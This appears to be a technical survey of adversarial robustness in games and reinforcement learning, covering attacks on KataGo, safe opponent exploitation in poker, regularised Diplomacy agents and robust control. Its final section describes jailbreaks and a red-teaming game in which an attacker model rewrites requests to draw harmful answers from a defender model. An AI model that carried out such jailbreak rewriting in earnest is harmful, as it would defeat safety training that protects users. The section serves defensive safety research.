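One of the test games illustrates the problem with several peaks. The first player chooses x and the second chooses y, both between −50 and 50. The first player tries to minimise

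x³ − 9x² − 2y²x³

while the second tries to maximise it. Guo and colleagues give x = 6, y = 0 as the equilibrium and report that PATROL finds it. At that point the function equals −108. If the first player switches to x = −50, it falls to −147,500, so x = 6 is not a best response. It is only the best choice nearby. In the game as printed, PATROL's success shows that it finds a local equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change. That does not protect an agent from an attacker who tries something completely different, as the KataGo attackers did.

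In six more complex games, including the robot contests and StarCraft II, two kinds of trained attacker generally won less often against agents trained with PATROL than against agents trained by self-play. The main exception was the four-legged sumo contest, where the results were about the same. The attackers did no better against each PATROL agent than the opponent trained alongside it. On the robot games, PATROL training took about 1.8 times as long as self-play.

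These failed attacks can't establish an upper bound on PATROL's exploitability. The theoretical guarantee doesn't either, because it gives no specific win rate. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee does not extend to turn-based games such as Go and poker. PATROL is therefore better described as a promising form of population training than as a proven defence.

### Developments since 2024

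The attacks on KataGo targeted networks from 2022 to 2024. According to KataGo's training site, version 1.16.0 came out in April 2025 and recorded new kinds of training data. The site also lists new networks from outside contributors, including one for very large boards. KataGo has since added support for transformer networks, but the experiment with a vision transformer gives little reason to expect that this alone will remove the weakness. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the full attack on a network newer than May 2024, so it is unclear how exploitable the current program is.

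*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies a different attack on self-play agents, in which the adversary removes some of the victim's legal actions instead of playing against it. Agents trained with five algorithms, including neural fictitious self-play, did badly under this attack. In Leduc poker, choosing which actions to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as removing them at random in a version with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a version with 5,531. An equilibrium policy has no guarantee against this attack, because removing actions changes the game.

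No published study appears to have attacked a regularised agent of KataGo's strength in the same way. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. mention the method behind DeepNash only as a possible defence for future work. In smaller games, Savcı and, separately, Holeček and Lisý trained attackers against regularised agents, with mixed results.

Regularisation could be tested directly by training two Go programs with the same network and compute, one with regularisation and one without, and giving their attackers equal budgets. Regularisation might help by keeping play more varied, though probably not enough to uncover the cyclic attack by itself.

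## Exploiting weak opponents while keeping a guarantee

Suppose the row player in the running example believes that the column player mixes evenly. Choosing the first action with probability p then earns 0.5p on average. For any p of at least 0.4, the guarantee is 1 − 2p.

| p | Expected payoff if the belief is right | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (equilibrium) | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
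| 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −1 |

Raising p by 0.1 increases the expected payoff by 0.05 and lowers the guarantee by 0.2. Reducing p below 0.4 lowers both, so the policies with p of at least 0.4 form a frontier, on which the row player can improve one only by giving up some of the other. Against a column player who always picks the first action, the same 0.1 increase in p gains 0.3, so exploiting large mistakes sacrifices less of the guarantee per unit of payoff gained than exploiting small ones.

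### Restricted Nash response

How far to move along the frontier depends on how much the agent trusts its model of the opponent. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability w and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most. The agent's equilibrium policy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. At w = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium policy, and at w = 1 it is a best response to the model.

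*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the modified game as a coin toss followed by one of two copies of the original game. In one copy, chance makes the opponent's moves with the model's probabilities, and in the other the opponent moves freely. Only the opponent sees the toss, so the agent must use the same policy in both. Any method that computes equilibria, such as CFR, can therefore compute the response.

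In the running example, a row player with p of at least 0.4 earns

w × 0.5p + (1 − w)(1 − 2p) = (1 − w) + (2.5w − 2)p

The coefficient of p is negative when w is below 0.8 and positive when w is above 0.8, so the answer jumps from p = 0.4 to p = 1 at that point. When the column player is free, it can always play its second action, which lowers its overall frequency of the first action to 0.5w. As long as 0.5w is below 0.4, the column player can cancel the model's bias.

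Larger games give a more gradual curve because the agent can start with the mistakes that yield the most expected payoff for each unit of guarantee it gives up. Suppose both players see a coin flip that decides which of two copies of the example they play. The row player expects the column player to mix evenly in the first copy and to use its first action 80% of the time in the second. In the second copy, the row player gains 0.2 of expected payoff for each 0.2 of guarantee it gives up, so it switches there at w = 0.5.

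| w | Row player's policy | Expected payoff | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | p = 0.4 in both copies | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | p = 1 in the second copy only | 0.80 | −0.4 |
| Above 0.8 | p = 1 in both copies | 0.95 | −1 |

The first step gains 0.60 and the second only 0.15, though each lowers the guarantee by 0.6. Poker has so many situations of this kind that the steps together look like a smooth curve.

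Johanson and colleagues prove that for any w above zero, no policy with at least the same guarantee as the restricted Nash response earns more against the model. The response maximises w times the expected payoff plus (1 − w) times the guarantee, and a policy that earned more without lowering the guarantee would score higher on that sum. The example shows a small gap in their conclusion that one can vary w to get the best response for any desired guarantee. The best policy with a guarantee of 0 is p = 0.5, but it is a restricted Nash response only at w = 0.8, where it ties with every other p from 0.4 to 1. The row player can still get it by choosing at random before each game between p = 0.4, with probability 5/6, and p = 1, with probability 1/6.

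### The frontier in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They grouped similar hands to shrink the game from about 10¹⁸ states to 6.45 billion, and computed each response in less than a day. To model a program, they typically watched it play 5 million hands against an opponent that called and raised at random, and counted its actions. They then chose w so that the response's exploitability was close to 100 mb/h (thousandths of a small bet per hand). By comparison, a player who always folds loses 750 mb/h. They define exploitability as one player's shortfall from the value of the game, not the average of both players' shortfalls.

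The table gives winnings in mb/h. "Others" is the average against the other six programs in the test and a near-equilibrium program, calculated from the published match results.

| Target program | Best response: target | Best response: others | Restricted: target | Restricted: others | Near-equilibrium: target | Near-equilibrium: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 | 59 |
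| PsOpti6 | 330 | −63 | 234 | 32 | 123 | 46 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 | 51 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 | 58 |
| S1239 | 106 | −11 | 111 | 52 | 70 | 54 |

Best responses won a lot from their targets but lost to almost every other opponent. Their exploitability in the simplified game reached several thousand mb/h, far worse than folding every hand. The restricted responses kept 62% and 71% of the best responses' winnings against the two PsOpti programs, but only 27% and 28% against A60 and A80. Those two programs make larger mistakes, and exploiting them fully requires giving up more than 100 mb/h of safety.

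The restricted responses also did worse than the near-equilibrium program against opponents other than their targets. This is easy to miss because the published averages include the target. For example, the response to A60 averages 78 mb/h overall, compared with 56 for the near-equilibrium program, but without A60 the averages are 7 and 51. A restricted response therefore limits the loss from being wrong about the opponent but does not remove it.

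One remedy is to choose among several responses during play. Johanson and colleagues gave a learning algorithm four restricted responses to choose from in matches of 1,000 hands. Against two competition programs not used in training, it won more than the near-equilibrium program did. The same algorithm did badly against them when given four best responses instead.

The limit of 100 mb/h applies only to the simplified game. A real opponent can distinguish hands that the agent treats as identical, so it may be able to win more.

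### Models built from limited data

Using a single w means trusting the model equally in every situation, even though an agent sees some situations thousands of times and others never. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) demonstrates the problem with Orange, a program that plays slightly too aggressively. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising w made the restricted response both more exploitable and less profitable against the real Orange. In situations that had never been observed, the model had Orange always call, so the response was tuned to exploit a habit that the real Orange did not have.

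Their data-biased response gives each information state its own w, for example

w = w_max × n/(n + s)

where n is the number of times the agent has seen the opponent act there, and s is a constant. In a state it has never observed, the opponent is completely free, so the agent prepares for the worst. This response did not overfit even at w_max = 1. With only 100 or 1,000 observed games it gained little, but as long as w_max was below 1 it also became only slightly more exploitable. It could learn from games that Orange had played against itself, which were useless for the original method. Merely ignoring unobserved states was not enough, because frequencies based on a handful of observations were also misleading.

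The formula has a Bayesian interpretation in which a prior of strength s acts like s imaginary observations. With w_max = 1, the data-biased response maximises the payoff under the least favourable choice of those observations. Suppose s = 5 in the running example and the column player has used its first action in 10 of 20 rounds. If all five imaginary observations were of the second action, the estimated frequency of the first would be 10/25, which equals the equilibrium frequency of 0.4. The row player therefore starts to exploit an opponent who plays both actions equally often only after 20 rounds.

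This protects against bad luck in the data, but not against a deliberate trap. A column player who knows the rule can pick its first action whenever the row player plays p = 0.4, without lowering its own payoff. Once the estimate rises above 0.4 and the row player switches to p = 1, the column player picks its second action and wins 1. In the long run this happens in about 60% of rounds, and the row player averages −0.52 per round, compared with 0.2 from equilibrium play.

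### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An agent that plays the same opponent repeatedly can avoid such traps. The principle of Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, is to risk only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away. The agent keeps a running total k, which starts at zero. In each round it may use any policy whose guarantee is at least v − k, where v is the value of the game. When it has seen the opponent's action b, it updates the total:

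k ← k + J(x, b) − v

where J(x, b) is the expected payoff of the agent's policy x against b. The guarantee ensures that k never falls below zero. After T rounds, k equals the sum of these expected payoffs minus Tv, so the agent earns at least the value of the game on average, even against an opponent who knows the rule.

The total must count expected payoffs rather than actual winnings. When both players in the example use their equilibrium policies, the row player still wins 2 in 16% of rounds by luck. If it treated those wins as gifts and risked them, it would lose money on average against a good opponent, because nothing would offset its unlucky losses.

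In the running example the rule never allows any exploitation, because the equilibrium policy earns 0.2 against both column actions and k stays at zero. Safe exploitation requires the column player to make an outright blunder. Suppose it has a third action that gives the row player 3, and uses it once. Then k rises to 2.8, and the row player can play p = 1, which risks 1.2 per round. If the column player was setting a trap and plays its second action from then on, the row player loses 1 in each of the next two rounds, and k falls to 0.4. That allows only p = 0.6, which loses 0.2 and brings k to zero. Over the four rounds the row player has earned 3 − 1 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is four times the value of the game.

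The rule sets an upper limit on risk, but risking the full amount can be unwise. When k is below 1.2, doing so against an opponent who really does mix evenly multiplies k by 2.5 half the time and reduces it to zero otherwise. At zero, the agent has to wait for another gift, so smaller risks would let it profit for longer.

The argument also assumes that the agent can see what the opponent did. In poker, a player who folds does not show her cards, so the agent often can't tell whether the fold was a mistake. To keep the guarantee, it must count only the smallest gift consistent with what it saw, which makes exploitation slower.

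Finally, the agent has to know v and a policy that guarantees it. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, point out that this is realistic only in small games, since agents for no-limit hold'em rely on approximate equilibria from simplified versions of the game. The accounting still works if the agent replaces v with the value that its best available policy guarantees. A row player who knows only the even mix, which guarantees 0, would gain 0.25 per round against an evenly mixing opponent and could start exploiting almost at once, but the rule would then guarantee only 0 per round instead of 0.2. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) also measures safety relative to the agent's starting policy, and requires that adapting to the opponent does not add to that policy's risk. Neither approach helps if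 nobody can compute the starting policy's guarantee, as with DeepNash or Ataraxos.

An agent can have a weaker kind of safety without gifts. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, by Wang, Boularias and colleagues, describes an agent that keeps a set of possible opponent strategies, which contains the real one with high probability. The agent's expected payoff exceeds the equilibrium payoff with high probability. In the running example, a 95% confidence interval around an observed frequency of 0.5 excludes 0.4 after about 97 rounds, and the row player could then safely raise p. This reasoning fails if the column player changes its policy, so an opponent could still lure the row player into raising p and then exploit the change.

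### Learned opponent models

Recent work tries to make these methods practical in larger games, where recomputing a restricted response for the whole game each time the opponent model changes is too slow. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) describes an agent that looks a limited number of moves ahead during play and uses a learned value function to estimate the value of the rest of the game. The agent learns this function once and can then respond to any opponent model. The version that computes a best response won more from the poker program Slumbot than earlier attack methods, but the paper calls it extremely brittle and recommends the restricted version against unknown opponents. If the value function assumes good play beyond the search depth, the agent cannot plan to exploit the opponent's later mistakes. *Adapting Beyond the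 Depth Limit* addresses this problem.

It is also hard to model an opponent accurately when information is hidden. In a game without hidden information, counting a fixed opponent's actions eventually reveals its policy. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) shows that existing methods can fail to model even a fixed opponent in small two-player games with hidden information. Suppose a poker player has a strong hand half the time and bets in 60% of games. She might bet with every strong hand and 20% of weak ones, or with 60% of both. When she bets, she has a strong hand 83% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, so the best reply may differ. If the agent rarely sees her cards, more data on how often she bets will not show which strategy she is using.

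*StratFormer* (2026) trains a model to recognise and exploit different types of opponent. Both the training and the opponent types start from a computed equilibrium, stored as a table with an entry for each information state. This gives a clear baseline, but it limits the method to games small enough for such a table, and real opponents may make mistakes that these types don't cover. Two other papers deal more directly with the risk of trusting an opponent model. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) adjusts restricted responses according to the agent's confidence, and *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) sets a budget for adapting to opponents whose play shifts.

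### Human play as the reference policy

When the likely opponents are people, an agent can use a model of human play as its reference policy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called piKL. It trains a network to imitate human players, then searches for good moves with a KL penalty for departing from the imitation policy. The penalty is meant to make the agent's play more human, so the method doesn't try to remove its influence.

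piKL was tested in no-press Diplomacy, the board game played without messages between players. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. They need to support each other's units to make progress, though only one can win outright. With a regularisation weight of α = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation, and scored 1.4 times as much as the imitation policy when playing against six copies of it. With α = 0.001, it did slightly better than unregularised search in both score and prediction, so mild regularisation toward human play did not weaken its play.

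*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends piKL and combines it with self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. In each search, the extended method draws the players' temperatures from a range, usually between 0.0001 and 0.1. Players with a high temperature stay close to human habits, while players with a low temperature play nearly optimally. Diplodocus plans against this mixture but chooses its own moves with the lowest temperature, except on the first turn. Like a restricted Nash response, this is a compromise between trusting the human model and preparing for stronger play.

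### The Diplomacy tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues compared the compromise with both extremes in a tournament with 62 human players. They entered two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different temperatures, alongside BRBot, an approximate best response to the imitation policy, and DORA, which learned by self-play without human data. Each agent played 50 games, each against six people who knew that one player was a program but not which one. The organisers paid the players by the hour to discourage collusion.

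In a drawn game, a player's score is the square of their number of supply centres divided by the sum of the squares for all players, so the average score is 1/7, or 14.3%. The ranking uses Elo ratings and includes the 43 participants with at least five games.

| Agent | Average score (± one standard error) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
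| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Diplodocus-High beat DORA by 14 points, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. This is good evidence that human data helps, especially since DORA's method had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy. Its lead over BRBot was only 4 points, less than the standard error of about 6. Bakhtin and colleagues say the results do not conclusively separate Diplodocus from BRBot or from the best humans. Their contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

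In games among programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, and BRBot scored 18%, each with a standard error of 1%. That difference is clear, but five of the eight programs in the test population used the same regularised search as Diplodocus, so the opponents were unusually similar to the ones Diplodocus had planned for.

Three expert players reviewed anonymised games. All named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, although one called Diplodocus-Low "very weak". Another liked its play but found its reasons for changing alliances predictable, and therefore potentially exploitable. The tournament could hardly test this, because anonymous players could not learn the agent's habits from one game to the next.

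### Guarantees with more than two players

For two-player zero-sum games, Bakhtin and colleagues prove that the last iterate of their search method converges to the unique regularised equilibrium. Jacob and colleagues prove that piKL's average policies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game, with an error proportional to α. Neither result extends to seven players, where independently trained agents can also settle on incompatible equilibria. Bakhtin and colleagues cite an earlier finding that two equally well-trained agents can each look very weak when playing among copies of the other.

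Two weaker guarantees hold for any number of players. First, the KL divergence of piKL's average policy from the human reference policy is, in the long run, at most the largest possible reward divided by α. With rewards of at most 1 and α = 0.1, the bound is 10, which would still allow the agent to always choose an action that people choose once in 22,000 times. At the lowest α Diplodocus uses, the bound is 10,000 and has no practical effect. The evidence that these agents play like humans therefore comes from the prediction tests.

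Second, the agent's average regret, measured with the KL penalty included, goes to zero whatever the others do. If all players learn this way without the penalty, their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing to one action in advance while the others kept playing as before. But low regret does not ensure a good score, because even the best policy in hindsight may do badly if the other six players attack the agent.

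An agent could still apply the rule for safe exploitation by treating all the other players as a single opponent. Its guarantee would then be what it can secure when they all work together against it. In Diplomacy that amount is presumably close to zero, so almost everything the agent earned would count as a gift, and the rule would permit nearly any risk.

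## Regularisation as protection against altered rewards and disturbances

Regularisation makes two learners converge, but it also gives some robustness to an agent that trains alone, because maximising reward minus a KL penalty is the same problem as maximising reward against an imaginary adversary who may alter the rewards within limits. However, the penalty sets those limits, and they may exclude the attacks a designer worries about.

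### One decision and an imaginary adversary

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. Let r(a) be the reward for action a, π the agent's policy, ρ the reference policy and α the temperature. An adversary who knows π lowers the reward of each action by c(a), where a negative c(a) raises it. The adversary must satisfy

Σ ρ(a) exp(c(a)/α) ≤ 1

The agent then loses Σ π(a) c(a) on average. To see how large this loss can be, subtract the KL penalty from it:

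Σ π(a) c(a) − α KL(π, ρ) = α Σ π(a) ln[ ρ(a) exp(c(a)/α) / π(a) ]

An average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, so the right side is at most α ln Σ ρ(a) exp(c(a)/α). The constraint makes that zero or less, so the loss is never more than α KL(π, ρ). The adversary can reach this maximum by choosing c(a) = α ln(π(a)/ρ(a)). Therefore

min over allowed c of Σ π(a) [r(a) − c(a)] = Σ π(a) r(a) − α KL(π, ρ)

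The right side is the usual regularised objective, and the left side is the agent's worst-case reward. This is an instance of convex duality, which represents a convex function as the maximum of the planes that lie below it. Here the convex function is the penalty, and each allowed alteration c gives one plane, Σ π(a) c(a).

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the result with two actions with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. With a uniform reference policy, the softmax rule and the formula for c give the following values.

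| Temperature α | Probability of first action | Change to first reward | Change to second reward | Payoff with original rewards | Worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.953 | −0.064 | +0.236 | 1.086 | 1.036 |
| 1 | 0.574 | −0.139 | +0.161 | 0.972 | 0.961 |
| 10 | 0.507 | −0.149 | +0.151 | 0.952 | 0.951 |

In each row, the adversary's changes give the two actions equal payoffs, just as an equilibrium opponent makes a player indifferent between the actions she mixes. The worst-case payoff falls as α rises because a higher temperature allows the adversary more alterations. At α = 1, an agent that always picked the first action would receive 1.1 with the original rewards, but the adversary could reduce that to almost 0.407. The regularised policy receives 0.128 less with the original rewards but guarantees 0.961 against the adversary.

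The same argument applies to every state of a longer task. Brekelmans and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid where it earned 5 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for stepping in water. In the state next to the goal, the imaginary adversary lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises the reward for moving toward the water.

### Entropy bonus or KL penalty

An entropy bonus leads to the same policy as a KL penalty toward a uniform policy, but the two suggest different guarantees. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that the entropy-regularised objective equals the worst-case reward over a set of altered reward functions. Brekelmans and colleagues write the constraint in that analysis without the reference policy, as Σ exp(c(a)/α) ≤ 1. If the rewards are unchanged, every c(a) is 0 and each term is 1, so with two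 or more actions the sum exceeds 1 and the set excludes the original rewards.

In the example at α = 1, the entropy version guarantees a value of 1.654, which is more than the reward for either action. This holds only because the adversary now has to raise the rewards. The value exceeds the KL version's 0.961 by ln 2, the constant difference between the entropy bonus and the KL penalty. Brekelmans and colleagues argue that the KL version is the more useful description because it includes reward reductions as well as increases. It also avoids the odd conclusion that more regularisation may make a policy less robust, which Eysenbach and Levine had drawn from their constraint.

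### When the protected set misses the attack

Even the KL version excludes many plausible attacks. Applying the same inequality to the constraint shows that Σ ρ(a) c(a) can't be positive, so the adversary can't lower the reference policy's average reward. If the reference policy is uniform over two actions, the adversary can lower one action's reward only by raising the other's by at least as much.

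Lowering only the first reward by 0.2 is therefore an attack outside the set. At α = 1, it reduces the agent's earnings to 0.857, below the guaranteed 0.961. If the attacker can lower only the second reward, regularisation leaves the agent worse off. After a cut of 0.5, the regularised agent earns 0.760, while an agent that always picks the first action still earns 1.1.

The two-by-two game from earlier sections shows why this protection does not replace learning an equilibrium. Suppose the row player trains alone against a column player who mixes evenly, with an even reference and α = 1. Its actions have expected payoffs of 0.5 and 0, so it picks the first with probability 0.622, and the theorem guarantees a payoff of 0.281. Changing the column player's policy changes the row player's rewards, but the protected set contains only column policies with q between 0.5 and about 0.664, all of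 which are at least as good for the row player as the even mix. A column player who always picks its second action reduces the row player's payoff to −0.245. An unregularised row player would do worse, getting −1, but the regularised player does better only because the penalty happens to pull p toward the equilibrium.

### Starting from the attack

In *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) work in the other direction. They start with a chosen set of alterations and derive the penalty that protects against it. If the adversary can change the list of rewards by a Euclidean distance of at most R, the penalty is R‖π‖, where ‖π‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities.

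With rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 and R = 0.5, the best policy picks the first action 73.4% of the time and guarantees 0.630. Always picking the first action guarantees 0.600, and the KL-regularised policy at α = 1 guarantees 0.615. For R up to 0.3, the best policy doesn't randomise. Randomising helps only when the adversary has to divide a limited budget among the actions. If the adversary can alter each action's reward independently, the agent can do as well by always picking the action with the highest worst-case reward.

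Derman and colleagues also describe sets of reward changes that reproduce the standard penalties. In their set for the KL penalty, the adversary can lower each reward by at most α ln(π(a)/ρ(a)). These limits change whenever the policy does, which makes the set an awkward description of an outside threat. The set that Brekelmans and colleagues describe contains this one and, for a KL penalty, is the same for every policy.

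### Disturbances that change what happens next

An adversary may also change where an action leads, for example by making the floor slippery. A penalty on the policy alone does not account for this, because the harm depends on how bad the new state is. Derman and colleagues therefore use the penalty

‖π‖ (R_r + γ R_P ‖v‖)

where R_r and R_P limit the changes to rewards and transitions, v lists the values of the states, and γ is the discount on future reward. The extra term makes the agent more cautious when the values at stake are large.

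The main benefit is speed. Standard robust planning solves a worst-case problem at every update, which took 118.6 seconds on a five-by-five grid. The regularised version took 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.01 for planning with no protection. Derman and colleagues also trained neural networks on three simple control tasks. The regularised agents performed about as well as explicitly robust ones when masses, gravity or forces changed, and each update took about a ninth of the time. They found no loss in ordinary performance, and in one task the regularised agent did better than both alternatives. However, the networks were trained with very small limits, and the theory allows only small changes to transitions when the agent plans far ahead.

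Eysenbach and Levine's result for changed transitions needs only entropy regularisation, but the agent must train on a different, pessimistic reward. This reward includes the logarithm of the original reward and a bonus for reaching states whose successors are hard to predict. The regularised objective then gives a lower bound on the worst case over a set of altered transitions. The bound requires positive rewards, and the agent generally needs a model of the environment to compute the bonus. They also acknowledge that their set differs from the ones robust control usually considers, so entropy regularisation may not protect against those other sets.

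In their experiments, entropy-regularised agents learned several ways to do each task. In one task, a robot had to insert a peg in a hole, and an optimiser searched for the worst place to move the hole. Both the regularised and ordinary agents coped with small shifts, but only the regularised agent succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither coped with larger shifts. In another task, only the agent with the largest entropy bonus withstood large disturbances. A small bonus added for exploration may therefore give little protection.

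### Training against an explicit adversary

Robust control can also give the adversary its own policy. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a "protagonist" to control a simulated robot in a zero-sum game against an adversary that pushed on the robot. They reasoned that many simulator errors act like extra forces. For example, unexpectedly high friction resembles a push against the direction of motion.

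Their method, RARL, alternates between training the protagonist against a fixed adversary and training the adversary against a fixed protagonist. The designer chooses where the adversary can push and how hard. In the Hopper task, for example, it pushes on the foot of a one-legged robot. If the limit on force is too high, the protagonist can't do the task and learns nothing.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with each method. The baseline was the same policy gradient algorithm with no adversary. The table gives the reward of the best policy without disturbances, along with one standard deviation.

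| Task | Baseline | RARL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 | +6.9% |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 | −1.1% |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 | −0.7% |
| Walker2d | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 | +8.0% |

Ordinary performance therefore fell by about 1% at most, and it rose on two tasks. Training on a different problem could not improve an exact solution to the undisturbed task, so the adversary probably helped the learner find better policies than the baseline had found. RARL's policies also earned more reward than the baseline's when Pinto and colleagues trained a new adversary against them, and they generally did better when the robot's mass or the friction changed. The new adversaries pushed in the same ways as those in training, so the changes in mass and friction are the better test of unfamiliar conditions.

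Robustness may not require a trained adversary. Eysenbach and Levine compared entropy regularisation with two later methods that train an adversary, on tasks where the robot's mass changed. Entropy regularisation did at least as well when the entropy bonus was large, though they ran only five seeds.

### An adversary that becomes more rational

RARL's alternating training can also be unstable. In the two-by-two game, training each side to completion in turn would make p alternate between 0 and 1 forever. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which RARL was unstable even on a basic linear control problem.

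The QARL method gives both players an entropy bonus, so the solution at any fixed pair of temperatures is a quantal response equilibrium. The adversary starts with a very high temperature, so its disturbances are almost random and the protagonist mainly learns the task itself. QARL then lowers the adversary's temperature in stages as the protagonist's performance allows.

We can see the effect in the two-by-two game by treating the row player as an unregularised protagonist and the column player as the adversary. The column player's softmax rule and the row player's best response give these solutions.

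| Adversary's temperature | Protagonist's p | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Above 7.4 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.562 | −0.124 |
| 1 | 0.481 | 0.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.408 | 0.184 |

Against a nearly random adversary, the protagonist always picks its first action, which works well against that adversary but is easy to exploit. As the adversary becomes more rational, the protagonist's policy approaches the equilibrium and its guarantee approaches 0.2.

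Reddi and colleagues report that QARL outperformed RARL and more recent baselines in both reward and robustness on simulated locomotion and navigation tasks. In the last stage, the adversary is fully rational and has no entropy bonus to stop it from cycling, which is the problem regularisation was meant to avoid. QARL still has an advantage there because the protagonist starts the stage with a competent policy.

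### Disturbances linked over time

An adversary that can push in any direction at every moment may be unrealistic. Wind that blows southeast now will probably not blow northwest a moment later, and an agent that prepares for such reversals may become too cautious. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) therefore limits both the size of each disturbance and its change from one step to the next. The disturbance can affect either the agent's observations or its actions. In most of the experiments, the limit on change is a fifth of the limit on size, so a full reversal takes ten steps instead of one.

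Every linked disturbance is also allowed under the usual limit on size alone, so the best linked attack can't do more damage than the best attack limited only in size. Yet Liang and colleagues found that linked attacks, by pushing steadily to one side, could topple walking robots that had withstood attacks limited only in size. They suggest that the narrower range of options makes strong attacks easier to find. The earlier tests had underestimated how vulnerable these robots were, and failed attacks on game-playing agents can lead to the same mistake.

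Liang and colleagues' defence, GRAD, applies PSRO to the game between agent and adversary, building up a list of policies for each and training each new policy with PPO. They prove that this converges to an approximate equilibrium when tasks have a fixed length and a finite number of actions. Their five test tasks, which range from Hopper to a humanoid robot, have continuous actions, so the proof doesn't cover them.

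The evaluation of GRAD used new attackers trained from scratch and reported the median of ten training runs. GRAD was more robust than earlier methods against both linked and unrestricted attacks. Since GRAD has no penalty toward a reference policy, this is evidence for training against a varied set of adversaries rather than for regularisation.

More recent papers continue both lines of work. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) deals with interference in an agent's actions, and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) with interference in its observations. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) combines softmax choice with risk sensitivity in a "risk quantal response equilibrium". The softmax keeps this equilibrium unique and makes learning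 more stable, as it does in self-play.

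## Attacker-defender training of language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get an answer with a jailbreak, a reworded version of the request. Training on a collection of known jailbreaks leaves the model open to new ones, just as KataGo remained open to new attacks after training on hand-built positions. Several research groups therefore train an attacker together with the model, so that each keeps adapting to the other.

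### The game

Each round starts from a seed, a short request that is either harmful or harmless. The attacker, a language model, rewrites the seed without changing what it asks for. The defender receives only the rewritten prompt and responds to it, and a third model, the judge, scores the result. The attacker wins if it gets a harmful answer to a harmful request or a refusal of a harmless one. Without the harmless seeds, the defender could win by refusing everything.

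Both players' objectives usually include a KL penalty for moving away from the model they started from. Without the penalty, the defender could lose much of its general ability with no drop in reward, because the judge checks little besides safety and refusals. The attacker could start producing strings of symbols that no person would write. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2026) explains that the penalties make the search manageable by keeping both models close to readable text, which is a small part of all possible strings.

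Unlike the players in the running example, the defender sees its opponent's move before choosing its own. If the prompt contains everything the judge considers, the best answer to it does not depend on how often the attacker sends it. A defender that gives the best answer to every prompt is then a best response to every attacker, so it does not need to randomise, and an exact learner would have no reason to cycle. The main difficulty, as with KataGo, is that training can visit only a tiny fraction of the possible situations.

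### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, which uses a single model as both attacker and defender. Each role reasons privately before writing, so the defender never sees the attacker's plan. A safety classifier judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender's reward places a weight h on harm and a weight f on refusals.

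| Judge's label for the prompt | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | h + f | h − f | −h − f |
| Harmless | h − f | h + f | −h + f |

The attacker receives the negative of this reward, plus a bonus if the judge gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed. Both roles also earn a bonus for following the required format. The KL penalty has a weight of 0.01. Because the two roles push the same parameters in opposite directions, Liu and colleagues rescale the learning signal separately for each role, and they found this rescaling critical. The full version also trains on helpful answers written by the original model, to preserve conversational ability.

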